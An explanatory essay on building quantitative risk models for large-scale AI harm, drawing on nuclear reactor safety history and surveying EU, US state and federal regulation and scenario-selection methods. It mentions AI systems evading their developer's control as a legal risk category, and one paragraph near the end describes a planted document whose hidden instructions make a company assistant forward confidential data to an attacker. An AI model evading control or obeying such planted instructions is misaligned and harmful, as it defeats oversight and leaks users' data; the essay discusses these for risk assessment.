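# Building risk models of large-scale harm from advanced AI, and why regulators want them

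## What a risk model is and where the method comes from

A risk model is a set of causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, with an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm is. Engineers build risk models of nuclear plants and aircraft, and banks and insurers build them for financial losses. Researchers have begun to do the same for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. They are mainly concerned with harm to a large part of society (societal-scale harm), such as mass casualties or damage in the billions of dollars. Governments want the results. The EU AI Act, California's law SB 53 and the commitments that AI developers signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul all recommend that developers assess such risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that they largely leave the method open.

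Most of the vocabulary comes from reactor safety. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Each answer to "what can happen" is a scenario, one specified path from a source of danger to a harm. The analyst attaches a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x* to each scenario *s*, and the risk is the whole list of triplets:

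R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

A toy list for cyberattacks on a small country might look like this. The figures are invented, and for simplicity at most one of the three events can happen in any year.

| Scenario | Chance per year | Damage | Chance of at least this much damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers lock one clinic's records for a day | 10% | $1 million | 11.1% |
| Attackers shut a hospital group for a week | 1% | $50 million | 1.1% |
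| Attackers stop the national payment system | 0.1% | $2 billion | 0.1% |

People often define risk as probability times consequence. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading, and the table shows why. Multiplying each row and adding the results gives an average loss of $2.6 million a year, which hardly sounds alarming and which no actual year would produce. About three quarters of it comes from successful attacks on the payment system, which do not happen in most decades. Kaplan and Garrick wanted decision-makers to look instead at the last column drawn as a curve, or at a family of curves, since the probabilities are themselves uncertain. By "probability" they meant a degree of belief supported by the evidence, not a counted frequency, so an analyst can give one for an event that has never happened. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, added that the list must contain every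 scenario, or at least every important one, which is hard to achieve.

### Scenarios, estimates and hazards

Filling in such a table takes two kinds of work, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls scenario building and risk estimation. Scenario building means laying out the causal steps that lead to the harm, and risk estimation means assigning them a likelihood and a severity. Estimates can be ranges rather than precise numbers, as in the UK government's National Risk Register, which sorts threats from pandemics to cyberattacks into bands of likelihood and impact.

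Without an estimate, a minister could not tell from even a well-researched scenario whether to spend money on hospital backups or on vaccine stockpiles. But an estimate alone is hard to check because it has no steps to dispute, and it tends to cover whatever the analysts happen to have measurements for. Touzet and colleagues see this in AI, where most published estimates measure only what a model can do.

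A capability is something a model can do, and it is at most a hazard, or source of danger. Kaplan and Garrick used the ocean as an example of a hazard that poses a great risk to someone crossing it in a rowboat but a small one to someone crossing it in the liner Queen Elizabeth. Similarly, an AI model's ability to write working malware is a hazard because someone could use the malware to attack a hospital. The developer can test for that ability and score it, but the harm, which is patients going untreated and the hospital losing money, depends on further events. A criminal gang has to get hold of the model, choose the hospital, break into its network and lock the records, and the hospital has to be unable to restore them. If the staff keep good offline backups, the same model with the same score causes only an afternoon of disruption.

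### The Reactor Safety Study

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, did not at first calculate how likely an accident was. Designers listed the accidents that engineers judged "credible", such as a major rupture in the cooling system, and had to show that the plant would cope with them. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a short history for the regulator, gives a meteor strike as an example of an event that was possible but not counted as credible.

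This left the AEC with frightening estimates of the harm an accident could do, but no probabilities. In a 1957 report, WASH-740, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a bad accident would cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in damage. For the likelihood, the AEC had only a poll of experts, some of whom refused to give a figure because they thought it was unknowable. A 1965 update, which the AEC shelved, raised the estimate to perhaps 45,000 deaths, simply because reactors had become larger. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two attempts to estimate the probability of a major accident. One put it as high as one in 500 years of operation, and the other put it between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per reactor per year.

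The older approach relied mainly on the containment building, which was supposed to keep radioactivity in whatever happened. In 1966, experts reviewing two large new plants realised that a molten core might break through it. From then on, regulators had to argue that a severe accident was possible but very improbable, and they had no good way to show that it was improbable. In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probabilities and consequences of accidents together. Its leaders hoped that the results would supersede WASH-740. Stephen Hanauer, the adviser who recruited Rasmussen, was less sure: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

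Rasmussen's team could not calculate the chance of a meltdown from past meltdowns, because American commercial reactors of the relevant type had run for about 200 reactor-years without one. So the team broke the meltdown into smaller events. They used event trees to trace what could follow an initial failure. If a pipe broke and coolant escaped, for example, the emergency cooling might start or fail, and if it failed and the core melted, the containment might hold for a longer or shorter time. For each safety system, they used a fault tree to work backwards to the failures that would disable it, such as a pump that does not start or a valve that a technician left shut. They had data on pumps, pipes, valves and human errors, even where nobody had data on the failure of a whole system, and from these they calculated the chance of each path. They then combined the possible releases of radioactivity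 with weather records and census figures, 140,000 combinations in all, to estimate deaths and injuries.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had just taken over regulation from the AEC, published the results in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400). The study put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or about one in 200 each year for a country with 100 reactors. Nuclear experts had long assumed that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event, so the new figure was fifty times theirs. The most likely meltdown would kill nobody, and an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths had a chance of one in 100 million per plant per year. The study also found, unexpectedly, that most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and single faults that knock out several backups at once. The sudden break of a large pipe, which designers had worried about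 most, contributed less.

Critics first attacked the executive summary. It compared reactor accidents with air crashes and hurricanes, for which good records exist, and concluded that 100 reactors were about as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 people. After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in 1978. The panel praised the method and called the study a substantial advance. It could not determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it believed the error bounds, given in the summary as a factor of five either way, were greatly understated. It also found that the study team had evaded some valid criticism of the draft, and that the text was so unclear that outside reviewers struggled to follow the reasoning.

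A deeper complaint was that any list of scenarios is finite, and the accident to fear is the one that nobody listed. Rasmussen's team admitted that they could not prove their list was complete, though they thought it unlikely that they had missed anything important. Kaplan and Garrick replied in 1981 that a risk analysis of any alternative to reactors would have the same gap, so the gap alone is no argument against reactors. They also proposed adding an entry to the list for everything nobody has thought of, and asking what probability the evidence supports for it. Their first reply is sound, but the extra entry helps only if there is evidence for estimating its probability.

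On 18 January 1979, the NRC's chairman, Hendrie, sent Congress the commission's response (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. But staff could still use parts of the study where the data were adequate, and could use the estimates to compare one design or requirement with another. The commission also supported wider use of the method, which engineers call probabilistic risk assessment.

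Less than ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve had opened as it should but then stuck open, and coolant drained away. The light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread the situation and turned off pumps that the core needed. The President's Commission on the accident classed it as a small-break loss of coolant that the operators' mistakes had turned from a minor incident into a serious one.

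The accident involved a small leak and human error, which Rasmussen's team had ranked near the top of its list of causes, but the team had not foreseen the sequence of events. Bartel notes that their analysis of a comparable plant, with a different manufacturer's reactor, contained no path in which operators shut off the pumps after misreading an instrument. A single accident is weak evidence on whether the estimate of one in 20,000 was right. The accident supported the ranking of causes much more than the total, and the January statement had already made roughly that distinction. Regulators returned to the method after the accident, and the NRC now uses it alongside the older design rules.

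### Why AI is harder than a reactor

Jackson and colleagues name WASH-1400 as an inspiration, but they think reactor methods fit AI poorly without a lot of adaptation. A reactor can release a large amount of radioactivity only if its fuel melts, so every important accident path included that event, and the WASH-1400 team could work outwards from it. General-purpose AI has no equivalent event. The same model can write malware, answer questions about a pathogen and operate a company's computers, and its users keep finding new things to do with it. Classical risk assessment assumes that engineers can specify the failures in advance, but with AI no one can rule out that most of the risk lies in Kaplan and Garrick's extra row for the unforeseen.

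An analyst also cannot break an AI model down into components with known failure rates, as Rasmussen's team did with a cooling system. Developers fit an enormous number of adjustable values to data rather than designing each component, and Touzet and colleagues stress that even the developers have no full blueprint of the model's internal logic. Testers can observe a model in the laboratory, but it may behave differently once it interacts with real users and other AI systems.

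Assessors also have little time to study an AI model, because developers release new ones within months. The Reactor Safety Study took three years and about $4 million, and it examined in detail two plants whose designs did not change. Even then, the team warned against applying its figures to the reactors of the year 2000, because designs would have improved by then. *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, a page from a project that adapts probabilistic risk assessment to AI, lists among the project's weaknesses that a finished assessment may quickly be out of date. It also lists unforeseen risks and the difficulty of getting different assessors to give consistent probabilities.

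Unlike faulty equipment, criminals and hostile states look for the weakest point and change their methods when a defence starts to work. An estimate of how often an attack succeeds can therefore become wrong as attackers learn. Security analysts have plenty of experience with this, but Jackson and colleagues note that existing frameworks for cyber risk assume human attackers with fairly stable habits and don't account for an AI system acting as the attacker.

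Rasmussen's team had no record of a reactor meltdown to work from, just as there is no record of the worst AI events. But the team did have data on reactor parts, and much of the equivalent data for AI is missing. Kaplan and Garrick held that when data is scarce, probability is all an analyst has left to use. The experts who would not give a number for WASH-740 feared that any figure would wrongly suggest the answer could be known. The later history of Rasmussen's study gives both sides some support. The NRC disowned the study's total risk estimate, but its ranking of causes, built from the same imperfect data, pointed to the kind of failure that melted the core at Three Mile Island.

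So far researchers have tried the method on only a few of the harms that AI might do. Jackson and colleagues cover only the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and parts of loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. They exclude job losses and biased algorithms, although they think some of the same questions of method would apply. Most of the published scenarios that Touzet and colleagues reviewed deal with a single field, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and they usually leave out some of the steps between hazard and harm.

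## What regulators ask for and why capability tests do not supply it

The laws and commitments that Jackson and colleagues cite call for risk assessment, but not necessarily for a risk model. Of the main texts, only a European code of practice explicitly calls for risk modelling, and signing it is voluntary. Three US states require developers to assess catastrophic risk but let them choose the method. A draft federal bill from the AI company Anthropic would let a court stop a model that threatens a specified amount of harm. The court could hardly do so without an estimate of that harm.

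### The European code of practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. They must evaluate these models, assess and reduce "systemic" (roughly, large-scale) risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The term "risk modelling" comes from the Safety and Security chapter of a code that independent experts wrote to help companies comply with the Act, and does not appear in Article 55 itself. The European Commission describes the code as voluntary in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). According to the Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), companies that sign the code can show that they comply with Article 55 by following the chapter, while others must show it by other means.

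The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full the steps that the chapter sets out. Signatories identify a model's systemic risks, write scenarios for each one, gather evidence and test the model. Measure 3.3 then commits them to "use at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" that build on the scenarios and the evidence. Under Measure 3.4 they "estimate the probability and severity of harm". They compare this estimate with criteria set in advance, allowing a safety margin, and release the model only if they find the risk acceptable. Before release, they send a report that includes the modelling results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

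This is close to the scenario building and risk estimation that Touzet and colleagues describe, but a signatory can complete it without producing a number. Measure 3.4 allows a one-word score such as "moderate" or "critical". Measure 4.1 has companies define risk tiers by what the model can do, and makes risk estimates in those tiers optional. A company could therefore model a risk, call it moderate, and base its decision mostly on a capability test, as long as it took the modelling into account. The phrase "state-of-the-art" also does little to narrow the choice of methods, because Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on which ones qualify.

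Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta has not signed any of it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), it can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines. Later that month it sent companies its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) says the safety requests covered security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*,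 by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, adds that providers of systemic-risk models also received questions about Article 55. Those questions may have covered risk modelling, but neither account mentions it. Such requests come before any formal proceedings, so they show that the AI Office is checking on companies but not what standard of modelling it will accept.

Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, argues that the Act also generally does not cover models that a company uses only for its own research, or tests that a company runs before putting a model on the market. An accident before release could therefore fall outside the rules.

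### Assessments without a method

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers internal use. Its main requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and, with each major release, summaries of their risk assessments and the results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from using their models internally.

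The definition of catastrophic risk is narrower than the name suggests. In the text archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things:

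- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

If a criminal gang used a model to help lock the records of one hospital after another, but the gang chose each target, the attacks would probably fall outside this definition however much damage they did in total. People would be directing them, and no single attack would be large enough. An estimate of the yearly damage from AI-assisted crime would therefore be useful, but it would not measure the risk that SB 53 defines. The law also gives no probability at which a risk becomes "material".

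It also does not name a method of assessment. The closest requirement is that the framework describe the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". A developer can comply by testing what its model can do and explaining where it sets those thresholds. State officials receive a summary, which may not let them retrace how the developer reached its conclusion.

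Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that, from January 2027, bring it into line with California's law. Both laws require developers to publish their approach to setting thresholds for catastrophic risk, as the law firm Davis Polk notes. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's statement of purpose, which calls for developers to take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", and they cannot do that without some idea of the scale. New York may go further than California on method, because the amended law gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance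 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 and added yearly independent audits of the largest developers, starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins (2026), another law firm, finds no equivalent in California or New York. Under the version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the rules and how good its internal controls are. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) describes the audits in the final law in similar terms. A developer that followed its own published method could therefore pass even if that method underestimated the risk tenfold.

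### Federal bills that depend on an estimate

Anthropic's draft bill sets almost the same harm thresholds as SB 53 but uses them to limit when the government can block a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays an October 2026 Politico story, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

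California requires a developer to explain how it assesses such a risk, while the draft bill would require a judge to decide whether one exists. A test score could show that the model is good at finding security flaws, but the government would still have to argue who would use the model, against what targets, and why the damage would pass $1 billion. That argument is a scenario with an estimate of severity. The draft is much vaguer about likelihood. If one evaluator took "imminent" to mean a 5% chance in the next month and another took it to mean near certainty, they could reach opposite conclusions from the same analysis.

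The main rival in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It combines published risk-management plans, incident reports, independent audits and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). An earlier draft used the familiar limits of 50 people and $1 billion (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, June 2026). Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, gives the bill's standard as "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". The bill would leave licensed verifiers to develop their own testing methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any verifier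 whose work proved poor.

A verifier has to judge how much risk remains, and whether that much is tolerable, before calling the mitigation adequate. The FRONTIER Act would therefore depend on risk estimates at least as much as Anthropic's draft would, and it would depend on them routinely rather than only in an emergency. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both proposals would override at least some state law. Trahan's office told Saxena (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026) that the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters under the House proposal.

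In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which included mandatory risk assessments and a government power to block risky training. Officials using that power before training would have no finished model to test, so they would have to rely on forecasts of what the model could do and what harm might follow.

CNA reports that the government forced Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. CNA does not give the assessment behind that decision, so the episode does not show whether officials can act well without a risk model. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would have had to persuade a judge that the harm could exceed the limit.

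### What a capability threshold leaves out

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model that triggers safeguards. For example, a company might decide to restrict a model to customers whose identity it has checked once the model can write working malware without help. Since the Seoul summit, companies have published frameworks built around such thresholds. Thresholds are useful because a developer can test for an ability before release, when it has no data on misuse, and because a model that clearly lacks the ability is unlikely to add much to the risk.

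The difficulty comes when a model passes the threshold. In an invented example, criminals attack hospitals 1,000 times a year, 2% of the attacks succeed without AI, and each success costs $5 million. The baseline risk, meaning the risk when nobody in the scenario uses AI, is $100 million a year. Suppose a new model raises the success rate to 6% for anyone who uses it. Researchers call the change that AI causes "uplift". The table shows how the uplift depends on things other than the model.

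| Situation | Successful attacks a year | Damage a year | Uplift in damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 20 | $100 million | None |
| Every attacker uses the model | 60 | $300 million | $200 million |
| Safeguards keep half the attackers from using it | 40 | $200 million | $100 million |
| Safeguards keep nine in ten from using it | 24 | $120 million | $20 million |
| Every attacker uses it, but better backups cut the cost of each success to $1 million | 60 | $60 million | $40 million |

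The model would get the same score on a malware test in all four situations where attackers can use it. A regulator with only the score could not tell whether to expect $20 million of extra damage or $200 million, or whether keeping out half the attackers was good enough. The regulator also could not choose between strict safeguards and better hospital backups. In this example, the safeguards leave less uplift, but the backups leave half as much total damage.

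Scores are also hard to compare across fields. If a model gets 80% on a hacking test and 60% on a virology test, that doesn't show that hacking is the greater danger. A risk model expresses both dangers in deaths or dollars, so a government can compare them. Jackson and colleagues add that the tests are imperfect even as measures of ability. One score may mix several skills, and a test stops distinguishing between models once they all do very well on it.

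Much of this case comes from people who build risk models and so have an interest in regulators wanting them. Several of Jackson's co-authors work at SaferAI, which develops such models and was also behind a letter urging the Commission to use its new enforcement powers. The weakness of capability thresholds follows from the arithmetic, so readers need not take their word for it. But the claim that anyone can estimate figures like the 2% and the 6% well enough to be useful does need evidence.

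### Why safety cases do not fill the gap

Some companies and researchers favour a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer starts with a main claim, such as "releasing this model will not lead to a major attack on hospitals", and divides it into smaller claims that it can support. It might argue that the model refuses to write malware, that users cannot easily get round the refusals, and that staff would notice and block anyone who did. Similarly, signatories to the EU code must justify in detail in their reports why the risks are acceptable, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

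A safety case covers more than a test score because it includes the safeguards and must connect them to a conclusion. But Jackson and colleagues note that it is not meant to cover every risk or to estimate likelihood and impact. In the hospital example, a developer could show with good evidence that its safeguards stop most attackers. Whether the model is then "safe enough" depends on how many attackers remain and how much harm each successful attack does, and the developer may have no evidence on either. Outsiders may also struggle to verify the supporting claims.

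Jackson and colleagues conclude that developers should use risk models and safety cases together, with the risk model supplying evidence for the safety case. A safety case can include estimates of harm, which a risk model can provide. It can also include evidence that is hard to include in a calculation, such as who has the authority to withdraw a model when something goes wrong.

### Objections to requiring risk models

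Critics can fairly say that the methods are not ready. The catastrophes have not happened, so nobody can check a model's predictions against them, and small changes in the assumptions can change the result a lot. Jackson and colleagues also note that when two groups model the same scenario with different structures, their results are hard to compare. This weakens the case above, because regulators want risk models partly to compare risks. California's legislators had a similar worry about auditors. An earlier version of SB 53 delayed yearly audits until 2030 so that, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, a "nascent industry" of AI auditors could grow. The final law does not require audits.

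The history of the Reactor Safety Study suggests that a risk model can be useful even when its total is unreliable. The NRC stopped relying on the study's total but kept using parts of it to compare designs. Similarly, Jackson and colleagues expect that two AI risk models could disagree widely about yearly damage and still agree on which safeguard would reduce it most. They also see value in writing out the steps before anyone attaches numbers, because this exposes missing evidence and shows which steps an attacker cannot do without. These are good reasons to require developers to build a model and show their working, but much weaker reasons to hold them to a numerical limit, because checking compliance with a limit requires a reliable total. The experts at Jackson's workshop thought that many current methods give only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover only some of the scenarios.

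A number can also mislead, as critics said of the executive summary of Rasmussen's study. Several workshop participants doubted that more detailed AI risk models would be better while the data are so poor, because the detail can make a guess look like a measurement. A company that wants to release a product also has a reason to choose assumptions that produce a low figure. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that, in the debate over the Illinois law, the industry group TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". That objection seems overstated for compliance audits, but it would be fair for a law that required auditors to certify an estimate of catastrophic risk.

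A judgement expressed in words is no less subjective than one expressed in numbers, though. Companies' frameworks use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" to describe help with biological weapons. Two people can agree on that phrase while one means a 10% rise in the chance of an attack and the other means a tenfold rise. If each gives a range and the assumptions behind it, they can find out where they differ, so publishing both is the better remedy for false precision. The EU code already accepts a probability distribution as an estimate. SB 53 is less helpful. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The exemption protects an honest developer whose estimate turns out wrong, but it probably also makes a conveniently low estimate hard to punish. Developers may also redact parts of what they publish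 to protect trade secrets or public safety, and those parts could include the assumptions that matter most.

Finally, a requirement to build risk models could favour large firms, which can more easily pay for the experts. A company with $500 million in revenue could afford a study on the scale of Rasmussen's, but a start-up might not. Lawmakers have mostly responded with exemptions. The heavier duties in California and Illinois begin at $500 million in revenue, and the EU code lets smaller companies give less detail in their reports. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. But they warned that the AI Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and that by some estimates hundreds of models will pass that mark within a few years. Unless the Commission changes the rule, many smaller companies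 could face duties meant for the largest.

Exempting companies by revenue protects small firms but makes the public somewhat less safe, because a company's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A small company with a very capable model could do as much harm as a large one, and it may have fewer people working on safeguards. California's legislators accepted this for now. They acknowledged in the opening findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

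## Choosing which scenarios to model

A risk model can cover only a small part of what an AI system might do. Before choosing scenarios, its builders have to settle what decision the model will inform, how to measure harm, how far ahead to look and exactly what they are assessing. These choices determine which scenarios are worth including and what readers can conclude from the final figure.

### Starting from the decision

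Suppose a regulator limits the extra damage from an AI system to $1 billion a year. A team models nine kinds of cyberattack and estimates that they would add $200 million. That does not show that the system is within the limit, because the attacks left out could easily add another $900 million. To show compliance, the team needs a cautious upper estimate, one that the true damage is unlikely to exceed. A low estimate can only show that the system is over the limit, as it would be if the nine attacks alone came to $1.2 billion.

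If better backups prevent three times as much damage as staff training across the modelled attacks, a hospital group choosing between them can probably choose backups without knowing the total damage. Jackson and colleagues think that enforcing a limit may require upper-bound estimates, but that ranking safeguards may require only a lower bound or the direction of an effect.

The decision also affects the unit of harm. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) measured the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks in US dollars per year. They chose dollars for simplicity and consistency, while recognising that attacks can also kill people or cause psychological harm. A yearly dollar figure suits a government planning a budget, but it is less suited to California's SB 53, which covers single incidents and counts casualties as well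 as damage. An attack on a hospital that cost $5 million and killed 60 patients would add little to a dollar total, yet it would pass the law's casualty threshold. The modeller could put a price on each death, but that would hide a contested value judgement inside the total. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) instead use six levels of severity, defined separately for deaths, economic damage, environmental damage and other kinds of harm.

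The time horizon matters because an event with a 1% chance each year has almost a 10% chance over ten years. A longer horizon includes more of the harm, but the modeller then has to forecast both AI and the defences against it. Jackson and colleagues doubt that one typical attack can represent even a full year, since attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors fix the period before they estimate any likelihoods, so that all their estimates cover the same length of time.

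Finally, a scenario can cover either a bare AI model or the whole system around it. Jackson and colleagues choose the system, including its tools and interfaces. A bare language model can suggest a command to an intruder, but if a developer connects the same model to a computer, it can also run the command, read the error message and try again. Tests of the bare model may therefore understate the danger.

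Safeguards are part of the system too, but Murray and colleagues leave them out of their cyber models. They assume that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous abilities, reasoning that determined attackers can currently get round most protections. This makes their estimates more cautious. If safeguards improve, Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the estimates by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access.

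### Crossing attackers, targets and attacks

One way to find scenarios is to list possible attackers, targets and types of attack, then combine them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses existing lists so that others can repeat the exercise. The attackers come from a five-level scale by the think tank RAND, which runs from hobbyists to the most capable states. The targets come from official American and British lists of critical sectors, such as health care and energy, and the attack types come from a study of real incidents.

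They counted 560 combinations. They do not show the calculation, but five levels of attacker, the 16 sectors on the American list and seven attack types would give that number. They could not model them all, because a single model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

The cyber paper explains how SaferAI got from there to nine. Murray and colleagues first merged the sectors into four groups whose members have similar weak points, attract similar attackers and suffer similar effects from disruption. They also reworked the attack types, because a term like "phishing" describes only one step. With help from cybersecurity experts, they defined whole attacks instead, such as a ransomware attack from break-in to extortion. They then matched attackers with targets, and each pair with attacks, using four rules:

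- favour attacks that have been common in the past
- drop unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure
- keep only attacks in which AI should help noticeably
- drop near-duplicates

The table lists the scenarios that survived. Level 1 stands for hobbyists and level 5 for leading states.

| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Wealthy or data-rich organisations | Phishing and fraudulent business emails |
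| Level 2 | Wealthy or data-rich organisations | Data theft and extortion using bought passwords |
| Level 2 | Wealthy or data-rich organisations | Theft of login details for sale to other criminals |
| Level 3 | Wealthy or data-rich organisations | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails |
| Level 3 | Small businesses in the same group | Ransomware, with a threat to publish stolen data |
| Level 3 | Large businesses in the same group | Ransomware, with a threat to publish stolen data |
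| Level 4 | Small infrastructure sites | Sabotage of industrial controls |
| Level 4 | Large infrastructure sites | Sabotage of industrial controls |
| Level 5 | Defence, government and communications | Espionage with malware that keeps changing its form |

The list includes two attacks in both large and small versions to test whether AI lets the same attackers take on bigger, better-defended victims. This is a good use of two places on the list, but it leaves only seven distinct attacks. None is aimed at the fourth group of targets, transport and emergency services.

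The third rule has a less obvious drawback. Because Murray and colleagues kept only attacks in which they expected AI to help, applying the average uplift across the nine to all cybercrime would probably overstate the effect of AI.

### Searching outwards from the AI system

A grid of attackers and targets cannot produce a scenario that has no attacker. Wisakanto and colleagues start from the AI system instead. Their assessors work through a catalogue with four main headings:

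- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as biochemistry
- affordances, meaning the inputs, settings and connections through which the system can act, such as open internet access
- impact domains, meaning the people, institutions and ecosystems that could suffer harm

Each heading branches into narrower topics and then into individual hazards. These hazards are only examples, and assessors add others to fit the system.

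For each topic, the assessor imagines that one feature of the system is as strong as it could plausibly become while everything else stays the same, and asks what new harm would be possible. The assessor considers harm from both the system's abilities and its mistakes. A system that plans expertly but is poor at foreseeing side effects might carry out a dangerous plan efficiently. More thorough assessments also cover pairs of features, because two features can be dangerous together when neither is dangerous alone. For example, knowledge of software flaws matters much more in a system that also has privileged access to a company's network.

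The assessor then links each hazard to a harm by working forwards from the hazard and backwards from the harm. Working forwards, the assessor might start with strong reasoning, which could let a system exploit a software flaw, disrupt a power grid and so harm the public. Working backwards, the assessor might start with mass manipulation of a population, which requires, among other things, a detailed model of human psychology. That in turn requires good reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour. Rasmussen's team used event trees and fault trees in much the same way for reactors.

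In one of the paper's examples of what this search can add, a company's AI assistant reads outside documents into its store of knowledge. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, and when the assistant later retrieves it, the assistant forwards confidential data to the attacker. SaferAI's grid would be unlikely to include this scenario, because it covers attackers who use AI as a tool rather than as a point of entry. Tests of the model alone would also miss it, since the danger comes from the connection to outside documents.

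In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues say the search produces a choice of scenarios that is systematic but potentially overwhelming. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes a lot of expert time, that assessors may fixate on the examples in the catalogue, and that each path gets less scrutiny than a specialist would give it. They think identifying the right danger matters more than analysing it precisely. When they described their workbook, it was an early version in initial user testing, so there is little evidence yet on whether it finds dangers that experts would otherwise miss.

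The two methods would work well in sequence. A team could start from the system and search broadly for candidate scenarios, then prune them to a few that it can estimate in detail. A company can lower its total risk estimate simply by dropping scenarios, so the pruning needs care. Touzet and colleagues note that people writing a safety case look for the minimum evidence needed for a credible argument. They cite the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who concluded that such arguments would work better if their writers tried to show that the system was unsafe. Her advice is also useful for choosing scenarios.

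### What the missing scenarios do to the total

The experts at Jackson's workshop regarded many current estimates as lower bounds because they leave out scenarios. SaferAI's models also leave out routes to success within each scenario. Modellers normally include a "leak" term to account for routes they have not described, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. However, the total is a lower bound only if the estimates that go into it are not too high. Overestimates of the modelled scenarios could outweigh the omissions.

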